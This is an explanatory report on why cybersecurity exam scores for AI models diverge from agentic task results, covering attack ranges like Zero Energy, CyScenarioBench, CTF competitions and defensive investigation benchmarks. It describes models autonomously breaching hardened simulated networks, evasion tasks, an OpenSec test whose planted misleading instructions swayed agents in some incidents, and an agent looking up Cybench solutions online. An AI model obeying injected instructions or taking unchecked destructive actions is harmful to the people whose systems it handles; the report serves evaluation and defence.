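Irregular, a company that tests the attack skills of AI models, designed its benchmark *CyScenarioBench* around this difference. The benchmark distinguishes three levels: a single task, a sequence of steps along one path, and a full campaign with several possible paths. The company bases each scenario on decisions that attackers made in real incidents, but sets it in a new simulated network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them.

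In a working draft of a design document, Irregular writes that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. The draft contains no scores to support this. Irregular also argues that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk" because they hide these failures. That seems backwards, since a test that hides failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

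Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the scores of two OpenAI models from 2026. The table shows success rates in per cent, which for FrontierCyber are converted from Irregular's counts of 34 and 86 out of 226 challenges.

| Test | What the model attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | single tasks | 94 | 100 |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | single tasks | 85 | 100 |
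| Evasion | single tasks | 51 | 52 |
| CyScenarioBench | multi-stage scenarios | 27 | 59 |
| FrontierCyber | real software and hardware | 15 | 38 |

GPT-5.6 Sol fits Irregular's description, as it scored 94 and 85 per cent on two sets of single tasks but 27 per cent on whole scenarios. However, long chains are hard even for a model with no particular weakness at planning. A model that succeeded at each step 94 per cent of the time, with no second tries, would finish a 20-step chain 29 per cent of the time.

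That explanation fits GPT-6 Astra less well. It succeeded in every attempt at the first two sets of tasks but failed in 41 per cent of its scenario runs, so the scenarios must require something that those tasks don't test. This could be evasion, or avoiding detection, because Astra succeeded at only about half of the evasion tasks and was no better than its predecessor. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, so its remaining problem is mostly reliability, which would matter less to an attacker who can try again unnoticed.

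FrontierCyber has no planted weaknesses, so a model may have to discover a new one. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones, which suggests the predictions weren't very good. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, Elite.

### The Critical level

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if it meets either of two conditions:

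- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this level out. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

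Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test's material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

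Irregular is more cautious, writing that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both may be right. OpenAI was applying its own definition to its own model, but the designation led it to restrict access to the model's advanced security functions, which gives it a commercial reason not to exaggerate. OpenAI cites exercises and expert tests as evidence and doesn't mention a multiple-choice score.

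### A range that lasted one test

AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network is much better protected than the one in The Last Ones and has no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

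AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the simulation in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in some headlines refers to the fastest run.

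A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team was there to respond. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), partly because the models did original security research that it hadn't seen from earlier ones.

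Zero Energy now distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models, but its success rates don't separate the two Astra models, which differ only in time and cost. A hard practical test can therefore go from unsolved to saturated in a single generation of models.

### What happened in CTF competitions

Live competitions show a similar change. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) combines published test results with observations of the 2025–26 season and three interviews. It concludes that agents now reliably solve easy and intermediate challenges in cryptography, web security and binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs).

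Models took longest to become good at binary exploitation. In the 2026 qualifiers of DiceCTF, a difficult international competition, they solved almost every challenge in that category except the hardest. At another event, Insomni'hack, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, a game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person. In mid-2026, models still had difficulty with challenges that required new mathematics or depended on one application's unusual logic.

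Some competition organisers hadn't noticed the change. The organisers of a beginners' event told the researchers that language models weren't much help and that their event needed no AI policy. After the event, the researchers' own agent solved 20 of its challenges in under ten minutes.

The study is a limited measure of what models can do alone, because the teams include humans and the researchers didn't run a controlled comparison. They also observe that models do best on challenges with many published solutions, and that a new type of challenge stays hard for models only until someone publishes a write-up. Some of the models' success may come from recalling similar solutions, much as leaked questions can raise an exam score.

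### Two questions left to gain

Keppler and colleagues tested 45 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so their tables have no scores for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview or Astra. CyberMetric80 scores for these models would add very little information, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each already answered 78 of the 80 questions correctly, and a later model could gain at most two. The standard error of their 97.5 per cent scores is √(0.975 × 0.025 / 80), or 1.7 percentage points, which is most of the 2.5 points left to gain.

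The success rate of OpenAI's models on CTF tasks rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model in August, so the 27 per cent is presumably its score. Even a perfect CyberMetric80 score for the November model would have been only 2.5 points higher than GPT-5's, while the CTF score rose by 49 points.

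GPT-3.5 Turbo could answer the questions in CyberMetric80, as its score of 95 per cent showed. Anyone who took that score as a sign that it could also carry out attacks would have been badly wrong. The test also understated later growth in models' skills, because scores had almost no room to rise. Both problems arose because CyberMetric80 no longer gave information about the skills that were changing.

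For the newest models, the gap between exam scores and practical performance can disappear. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in 100 per cent of its runs, so no exam score could overstate its performance there. CyberMetric80 scores barely changed between GPT-5 and Astra, so a government agency that watched only that benchmark would have underestimated the improvement.

Easy exams are part of the problem. GPT-5 scored more than 18 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Cisco questions, with some room for a larger gap, but the two models scored nearly the same on the harder Fortinet questions.

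### The case that question scores predict task skill

A serious argument for question scores as predictors of practical skill is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, including very different ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied this pattern across about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the differences in a large table of results. One component accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the variation across standard benchmarks, and three accounted for about 97 per cent.

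They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these components to scores on more complex tasks. In its simplest form, a model with general ability *S* gets a task score of 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bS*)), where *a* sets how easy the task is and *b* how steeply the score rises with ability. Using such curves, they could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from simpler, non-agent benchmarks.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, applied the idea to Cybench. They checked several forecasting methods on 38 models and chose one with two steps. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, and then uses that rating to predict the Cybench score. This supports the existence of a general ability that also shows up in attack exercises. It is weaker support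 for security exams, because the Cybench forecast doesn't use any.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also finds a strong common factor in benchmark scores. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a second, smaller factor. Models that score high on it, notably Anthropic's Claude models, are relatively good at agent tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and at understanding images. Two models with equal general ability can therefore differ in the agent skills an attack exercise needs.

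Exam and exercise scores can also differ very widely even when a common factor underlies both. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, using the curve above with *b* = 1 and *a* set to 3 for an easy exam and −3 for a hard cyber range. Scores are percentages.

| General ability *S* | Exam | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 50 |
| 6 | 99.99 | 95 |

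In this table, a single ability determines both scores, and the two tests would rank all the models identically if the scores were exact. But on an 80-question exam, the last two models would both usually score 100 per cent, even though one completes the range nearly twice as often as the other. The results from 2023 to 2026 look a lot like those in the table.

### A high correlation among similar models

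The other problem is that researchers usually calculate these correlations over models of very different ability. Siddiq and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.9 between question scores and performance on practical work, with models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini. Almost any test can separate those two, but a buyer is more likely to be choosing among three or four strong models.

When the models being compared have more similar question scores, the correlation falls even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the correlation over all models is *r*, and the spread of question scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of its original size, the new correlation is *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²). The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every question score.

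| Spread of question scores compared with all models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.72 |
| A quarter | 0.46 |
| A tenth | 0.20 |

The 2025 models' CyberMetric80 scores are at or below the bottom end of this table, since most of their remaining spread is noise. One might expect the correlation of 0 among the four models in CAIBench under these conditions, although four models are too few to confirm it. Question scores can therefore be decent for separating weak models from strong ones but poor for choosing among the strong ones. A harder exam with a wider spread of scores would do better, but it still wouldn't measure the second factor that Epoch describes.

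### Why attack skill isn't defence skill

Breaking into a hardened network in an attack exercise such as Zero Energy doesn't establish that a model can defend one. An attacker needs only one route that works, and an agent can try a dozen others first without consequence if nobody is watching. A defender has to notice every route the attacker used, usually without knowing how many there were. Success is also easier to recognise in an attack. On Zero Energy, the agent had to recover one particular secret, whereas a threat hunter who finds nothing may have a clean network or may have missed the intruder.

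Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps in the attack exercise The Last Ones on average, but in Simbian's defence test it flagged only 3.8 per cent of the malicious log records. Even by the more lenient average per tactic, it missed more than half of the evidence. Mythos Preview and Astra have no results from that test, so it is unclear how far defence skills have risen along with attack skills.

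Some attack skills are also useful for defence. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can help its maker repair them before anyone else finds them, and AISI says that defenders have reported significant advances in this with recent models. This work is valuable, but it is a different task from deciding whether an encrypted transfer at three in the morning is a theft or a backup.

The attack exercises also don't show how the models would fare against a good defence. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Help Net Security reports that he does think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks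 on their own. A test of both attack and defence would put a defending team, human or AI, on the range during the attack and score whether it spots the intruder and keeps the company's services running.

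## Why question scores and task performance come apart

A security exam and a live investigation differ in almost everything, including the format, the material, the tools and the marking. To isolate one cause of the gap in performance, an experiment must give the same model the same material and change only one condition. Several studies come close to this, usually for one cause each.

Two tests from 2026 fill gaps in older ones. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) puts an agent in charge of stopping an attack still under way. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately measures what evidence an agent could have found, what it found and what it cited in its report.

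| Cause of the gap | Isolated by | Only suggested by | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed options turn recall into recognition | Ji and colleagues: same questions with and without options | Suryanto and colleagues: open questions that also ask for more | Open answers |
| Someone has already selected the evidence | Wu and colleagues: same questions with all tables or only the alerts | *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* set against Tsegai and colleagues | Full logs, with no hint where to look |
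| Missing tools or a poor scaffold | Ji and colleagues; Tsegai and colleagues | Sanz-Gómez and colleagues: model and scaffold changed together | Several good scaffolds per model |
| Many dependent steps | No study | Irregular: single tasks and whole scenarios | Correct intermediate results at each step |
| False alarms cost nothing | Barnes: same runs, two measures | Anand and colleagues: all attacks found, many false alarms | Separate counts of misses and false alarms |
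| "I do not know" earns nothing | Eltahir and colleagues: right answer deleted, outside security | Wang and colleagues: a label for insufficient evidence | Points off for wrong answers |
| The scoring rule lowers the task score | Deason and colleagues: exact and partial credit | Chakraborty and colleagues: fixed patterns for correct log entries | Partial credit reported beside the strict score |

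### Options, evidence and tools

Of the explanations for this gap, the presence of answer options has the cleanest experimental evidence, because Ji and colleagues removed the options and left the questions almost unchanged. But CyberSOCEval also provides answer options, and models still do badly on it.

In October 2025, Deason and colleagues revised the range of the models' malware scores up from 15–28 to 23–34 per cent, after a Microsoft team found a bug in the benchmark's code. Even allowing for exact-match scoring, the models had trouble reading the evidence, a skill that ordinary security exams don't test.

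The work seems even harder when the model also has to find the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* supplies a traffic recording with each alert, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96 of 100 alerts correctly in one set. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, where agents have to search for the evidence, the five standard approaches missed at least 40 per cent of the attacks. The two tests used different models and alerts, so comparing them can't show how much the searching matters. Even with supplied evidence, a high score can mislead when few of the alerts are real attacks. In another set, GPT-5 got 34 of 35 alerts right but missed one of the five real attacks, and closing every alert would have scored 30.

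Selected evidence can't fully explain the gap between question scores and task performance. Wang and colleagues supply the records in SecLog-Bench, and even the best model got most cases wrong. Vague labels are unlikely to account for most of these errors, since two human reviewers working independently agreed on 92 per cent of the labels.

APTInvestBench shows where agents fail in an investigation. The agent starts with three leads, two of them harmless, and has to reconstruct an attack from the logs. An attacker's action counts as found only if the retrieved records are enough to prove it, and 70 per cent of the provable actions need at least two records. Across eleven models, agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3 per cent of the provable actions on average, but cited enough for only 25.0 per cent. They therefore lost about 56 percentage points in the search and another 19 between the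 search and the report. An exam that supplies the evidence can't measure the loss in the search, which is the larger of the two.

Better agent software can close some of the gap between question scores and task performance. With the same model, Ji and colleagues' improved agent solved 34 more of 100 CTF challenges than the original agent. Replacing the model with OpenAI's stronger o1 then added 11 more. The software change made the larger difference on that set, but it also came first, when more challenges were still unsolved.

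More tools don't always help this much. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on finding vulnerabilities in five practice applications. External tools brought only modest gains, but a set search method raised coverage above 50 per cent. The paper concludes that security needs its own specially trained models. The result supports a simpler remedy at least as well, because general models improved once they had a procedure to follow. In SecRespond, Wang and colleagues also found that a written procedure brought large gains on some machines.

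### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

Suppose an investigation has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of its investigations. To complete 90 per cent, it would need to get each step right 99.5 per cent of the time. Two models that scored 95 and 99.5 per cent on an exam would look similar, but if those were also their success rates per step, the second would complete two and a half times as many investigations as the first.

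Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tests on software, reasoning and security tasks. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. This model fitted the data about as well as the more complicated curve METR used. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

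An agent's chance of completing a task depends heavily on whether it can recover from failed steps. The table assumes that each attempt at a step has a 95 per cent chance of success, and that an agent retries a failed step once if it notices the failure. All figures are percentages.

| What the agent does about errors | Success per step | Investigations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never notices them | 95.0 | 36 |
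| Notices half | 97.4 | 59 |
| Notices nine in ten | 99.3 | 86 |
| Notices half, but spoils 2 per cent of its correct steps | 95.5 | 40 |

The last row is realistic, because reviewing can do harm, as it did in Tsegai and colleagues' test.

How often an agent notices its errors depends on the model and the task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. Investigating logs poses both problems, whereas a failed step in an attack is usually obvious at once. Agents therefore probably correct fewer errors in defence than in attack.

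Steps aren't independent either. Suppose half of all investigations are easy, with 99 per cent success per step, and half are hard, with 91 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, but the agent now completes 48 per cent of 20-step investigations instead of 36. Most of the runs that get through 20 steps are easy ones, so the failure rate at the next step seems to drop from 5 to about 2 per cent, even though no investigation became easier.

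This effect makes METR's data harder to interpret. In 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate and concluded that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success by task length can't show this decline, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

Running every task twice helps tell the two explanations apart. In the example with easy and hard investigations, the agent would succeed both times in 35 per cent of cases. If all investigations were equally hard, with the same overall success rate, it would succeed both times in only 24 per cent. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way, no model showed a clear fall in its failure rate within tasks. For five leading models in the older version of the data, the rate seemed to rise. These conclusions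 depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that a task taking a person two hours behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour.

The many-steps model is plausible for security work, but nobody has isolated the effect of the number of steps. Irregular's results fit the model, but its longer scenarios also require other skills. A direct test would start the same investigation at several points and give the agent correct results for the steps it skipped. Kassianik and colleagues supplied earlier findings for most of their Splunk questions, but didn't compare this with having the agent start from the beginning.

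### When wrong answers are free

Most exams score a wrong answer and a blank as zero, so it makes sense to guess. Guessing is riskier in security work, where a wrong action can shut down a payroll server.

Barnes measures such actions directly. As an attacker moves from a phishing e-mail towards stealing data, the agent has 15 steps to read logs and isolate machines, block web domains or reset accounts. Each correct containment earns 1 point and each wrong one loses half a point, up to a cap. There is no penalty for failing to stop the attacker. The table gives results for 40 incidents per model, with counts calculated from Barnes's percentages.

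| Model | Average reward | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 37 | 26 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 40 | 33 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 30 | 23 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 25 | 18 | 10.6 |

GPT-5.2 has the second-highest reward but took a wrong action in the most incidents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest reward and took a wrong action in the fewest. Both measures come from the same runs, so the rankings differ only because of the scoring rule.

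Barnes concludes that Sonnet is partly calibrated, meaning somewhat better at judging when to act, and that GPT-5.2 is not calibrated. The counts support this only weakly. Sonnet took a wrong action in 72 per cent of the incidents where it acted, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-5.2, and with so few incidents the difference could be due to chance. Both models took about six in ten of their actions without first checking trusted evidence about the target. The main difference is that Sonnet acted less often, which avoids wrong actions but also leaves some attackers free to continue.

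Agents also need a reason to admit that they don't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and "I do not know" earns zero. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, that means being more than 75 per cent sure. An ordinary exam has *L* = 0, so the model should always answer. OpenSec discourages admitting ignorance even more, since its agents lose half a point for each detail of the attack they report as unknown, and Barnes lists no penalty for reporting a wrong detail.

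SecLog-Bench gives credit for recognising insufficient evidence, but it lists that answer among the choices. In Eltahir and colleagues' reading tests, models gave fewer false answers when "none of these" was listed as an option. An analyst who asks a model to explain an alert usually doesn't mention that the evidence may be insufficient.

### SentinelLABS and the missing workflow

SentinelLABS, the research group of security software vendor SentinelOne, raises several of these objections in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*. It reviewed ExCyTIn-Bench, CyberSOCEval, CTIBench and Meta's CyberSecEval 3, which mostly tests for misuse risks.

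SentinelLABS's main criticism is that these benchmarks test isolated questions, while security teams work continuously. Analysts handle queues of alerts, connect incidents that seemed unrelated and revise their theories as new information arrives. In the benchmarks, someone has already asked the right question and usually collected the evidence, and mistakes have no real consequences. None of the four benchmarks records how long a system takes to detect, contain or repair an attack. SentinelLABS concludes that a security team can't tell from a high score whether a model will improve the team's work.

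SentinelOne has an interest in this conclusion, because doubts about general models benefit companies that build security products around them. It also competes with Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which made or helped to make two of the four benchmarks. Some of the criticism is careless. SentinelLABS calls CTIBench another multiple-choice exam, although four of its five tasks are not multiple-choice. SentinelLABS also says in its summary that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models, but CyberSOCEval uses a simple program to mark answers.

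The central complaint is nevertheless right about those four benchmarks. Newer ones answer parts of it:

- *SIR-Bench* (2026) uses 794 cases to check whether an agent finds new evidence or merely repeats the alert.
- SecRespond grades agents on honesty about their confidence, on checking that a repair worked and on assessing the harm to the business.
- APTInvestBench starts with unverified leads and no question about a particular account or file.
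- OpenSec penalises wrong actions and lets the attacker make progress while the agent investigates. It also plants misleading instructions in the evidence, and the more convincing ones influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25 per cent of incidents.

Timing is still the weakest part of these tests. OpenSec records when an agent first tries to contain the attack, but it counts steps instead of minutes and includes wrong actions. GPT-5.2 is the fastest of the four models by this measure, although it took a wrong action in the most incidents. The time to the first correct containment would be more useful. None of these tests covers a team's shift with hundreds of unrelated alerts, so the complaint about workflow still largely holds.

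SentinelLABS's argument also omits a comparison with people. The agent in *SIR-Bench* rejected 73.4 per cent of false alarms, and human analysts reject 70 to 80 per cent, according to the same paper. The agent's rate looks poor next to an exam score of 90, but it is within the human range.

### Strong attackers and weak hunters

Claude Opus 4.6 did well on attack ranges but badly on Simbian's hunting test. This may be because models lack investigative skill or because the hunting test gives them too little guidance.

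APTInvestBench gives some support to the second explanation. With the full logs available, GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in attack tests, retrieved enough evidence for 80.3 per cent of the provable actions. The fixed searches that every agent ran on its three leads would have found only 16.4 per cent, so Astra evidently did much more than follow those leads.

This is still easier than hunting without any lead, and an agent can retrieve a record without recognising what it means. Wang and colleagues count a record as retrieved even if the agent never read it in full, so broad searches can raise the score. The main comparison also covers only ten simulated attacks. Defensive skill has probably risen along with attack skill in the newest models, but 80 per cent overestimates how much of an unknown attack Astra would recognise.

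### Faults in the test and faults in the model

Tests differ in whether they list answer options, preselect the evidence and penalize mistakes, and in how strictly they mark answers. Changing any one of these can shift the same model's score by tens of points. The size of the gap between a model's exam and task scores is therefore a poor measure of how far it falls short in practice.

Multiple-choice scores also hide weaknesses in the models themselves, which a better exam could reveal but not fix. Models, like the students in Ji and colleagues' test, recognise more answers than they can produce. Some models choose an explanation when none fits, or act before they have checked the target. Agents' reports also leave out evidence that their own searches returned.

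Security work involves long chains of steps, and even perfect tests would not change that. How much these chains lower performance depends on how often the model makes errors and how many of them it detects. The scaffold is separate from both the model and the exam, so a security team can improve it without waiting for a new model, as Tsegai and colleagues did.

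## How to combine question tests and task tests

Official guidance on testing language models is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026, and *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on that draft in July. *Best Practice* covers multiple-choice and open questions in detail but leaves tests of agents and studies with human users to other publications. An evaluator therefore has to add these tests and studies, which are the closest to real security work.

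Together with the experiments on security models, the guidance suggests six steps:

1. Write down the decision and the job, and set minimum scores before testing.
2. Use a question test to reject models that lack basic knowledge.
3. Test a sample of the same knowledge as an option question, an open question and a task.
4. Run tasks on unseen material, and state the scaffold, the budget and the number of runs.
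5. Have people do the same tasks.
6. Try the system beside analysts before it acts alone.

### The decision comes first

A team that wants incident summaries needs different evidence from a team that wants to close alerts automatically, even if both are considering the same model. An agency that wants to know whether the model could help attackers needs a third kind of evidence.

| Decision | What the questions check | Task to run | Main result |
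|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model to summarise incidents | Does it know the terms? | Summaries of full-length case files | False and missing facts |
| Let it close alerts | Does it know common attacks? | Triage of mostly harmless alerts | Missed attacks and false alarms, counted separately |
| Release it to the public | Does it have hazardous knowledge? | Attack exercises with the best available scaffold | Success in any of several attempts |

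Whether an agent is accurate enough also depends on how much supervision it has. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) examined construct validity in 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and drew up a checklist for benchmark makers. They warn that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

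*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two older checks to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities don't give results that are too similar. A security exam should therefore rank models much as a security task does, and somewhat differently from a general exam. If it ranks them just as a general exam does, it probably measures general ability, and the evaluator could have used existing scores.

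MITRE, the organisation behind ATT&CK, matched tests of attack skills to the ways a model might be used. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests. The first is a multiple-choice quiz, and the second uses data of the kind collected by BloodHound, a program that maps accounts and permissions in a Windows network. In the third, the model attacks a simulated network. MITRE's slides for *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (2024) assign the quiz and the BloodHound test to models that advise an attacker, and the simulation to models that work with an attack platform.

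DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90 per cent of the quiz questions correctly. Under MITRE's scheme, this is evidence that it could advise an attacker, but not that it could carry out an attack. For the simulation, Kouremetis and colleagues highlight the progress of different models, from the Llama and Mixtral families, so the headline results don't show how well any one model can apply what it knows.

### What a cheap screen is good for

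Question tests can cover far more topics than task tests. With 2,000 questions, an evaluator could ask five or six about each of the 345 knowledge points in CSEBenchmark, whereas a few dozen simulated attacks would leave out most of them. Question tests are also easier to repeat, since they need no simulated network and little or no scaffold.

Question tests are also cheaper to run than task tests. Running Claude Opus 4.6 once on each of the 26 campaigns in Simbian's threat-hunting test costs about $467, at $17.98 per run. Asking 2,000 questions would cost $10 if each question and its answer took 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10. Long reasoning could multiply that figure several times, but the questions would probably still be cheaper.

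The larger number of questions also makes the score more precise. For *n* independent items and a score of *p*, the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table applies this formula to invented scores, treating each task episode as a pass or a fail.

| Test | Score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 questions | 85% | 83.4 to 86.6% |
| 26 task episodes | 50% | 31 to 69% |
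| 26 episodes, five runs each | 50% | 35 to 65% |
| 2,000 task episodes | 50% | 47.8 to 52.2% |

Running each episode five times adds less information than running new episodes would, because an agent that fails an episode once is likely to fail it again. With the table's assumed correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same episode, the 130 runs are equivalent to about 43 independent ones. At Simbian's price, 2,000 episodes would cost almost $36,000.

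Partial credit can narrow the interval without more campaigns. If an agent's recall varied between campaigns with a standard deviation of 15 points, 26 campaigns would give its average to within about 6 points. But an evaluator shouldn't count every malicious event as a separate trial. An agent that misses one event often misses similar ones in the same campaign, so counting them separately would make the interval much too narrow.

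Small question tests can be imprecise too. Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 per cent on a 30-question version of MITRE's quiz, while GBHackers gives 91.8 per cent for the 183-question version. A model with a true accuracy of 91.8 per cent would answer all 30 questions correctly about 8 per cent of the time, so the two results don't contradict each other.

NIST published statistical guidance in February 2026 that distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its expected accuracy on similar questions. A confidence interval from a 2,000-question test shows the uncertainty in the model's accuracy on similar questions. It doesn't give a margin of error for triage or threat hunting, and adding more questions won't change that.

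The Network recommends automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool, alongside regular human review. A screening test should have a low pass mark. In CTIBench, a pass mark of 60 per cent on the multiple-choice questions would have rejected GPT-3.5 Turbo and kept Llama 3 8B, which did worse on all four practical tasks. Once a model has passed, evaluators should give little weight to its exact question score. An evaluator who doubts the questions can also run them without the first line or pool the options.

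### One piece of knowledge tested three ways

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find the ways an intruder might get back into a machine. One such way is a scheduled task that restarts a malicious program after a reboot. The evaluator can test this knowledge in three forms:

- **Option question:** Which of these four changes would restart a program after a reboot?
- **Open question:** Where on a Windows machine would you look for programs that restart themselves?
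- **Task:** Here are a machine's disk and logs, and an alert about a suspicious connection. Find everything that has to be removed.

The pattern of results helps to locate the failure.

| Options | Open | Task | Likely problem | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Failed | The model lacks the knowledge | Supply the facts and repeat the task |
| Right | Wrong | Failed | It recognises the answer but doesn't recall it | Add a checklist or a search tool |
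| Right | Right | Failed | Searching, tools or judgement | Hand over the relevant records, then try another scaffold |
| Wrong | Wrong | Passed | The question is faulty, or the agent found the answer elsewhere | Read the answer key and the log of the run |

A single set of three isn't enough for a diagnosis, because the model may have guessed the right option. With 40 sets, the evaluator could see which pattern is most common. The checklist is worth trying because a written procedure helped Claude Opus 4.7 in SecRespond.

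Developers' own evaluations usually don't match questions to tasks in this way. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) combines public question sets with 40 CTF challenges and studies with human experts. The questions cover subjects such as secure coding and network forensics, but the challenges come from a separate public pool. If the model fails a challenge, its question score is weak evidence of whether it lacked the necessary knowledge.

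### Unseen tasks and repeated runs

Public tasks may be in a model's training data, and an agent with internet access can look up solutions, as GPT-5 did on Cybench. MITRE's quiz makes memorising harder by changing user names and network addresses each time. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on hidden data, but its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. A security team can instead test models on its own closed cases, but it should recheck them first because an analyst may have closed a real attack as harmless.

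Evaluators can also make a test too easy by adjusting the prompt until the model does well on it. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. With 26 campaigns, this would leave only five to eight. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. With so few campaigns, it makes more sense to adjust the prompt on different material, such as an old public exercise.

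The Princeton researchers recommend running each task several times, and they use five runs themselves. A single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two triage agents are each right 70 per cent of the time on ten types of alert. One always fails on the same three types, so the team can send those to a person. The other fails on different types each time, so no such rule would help.

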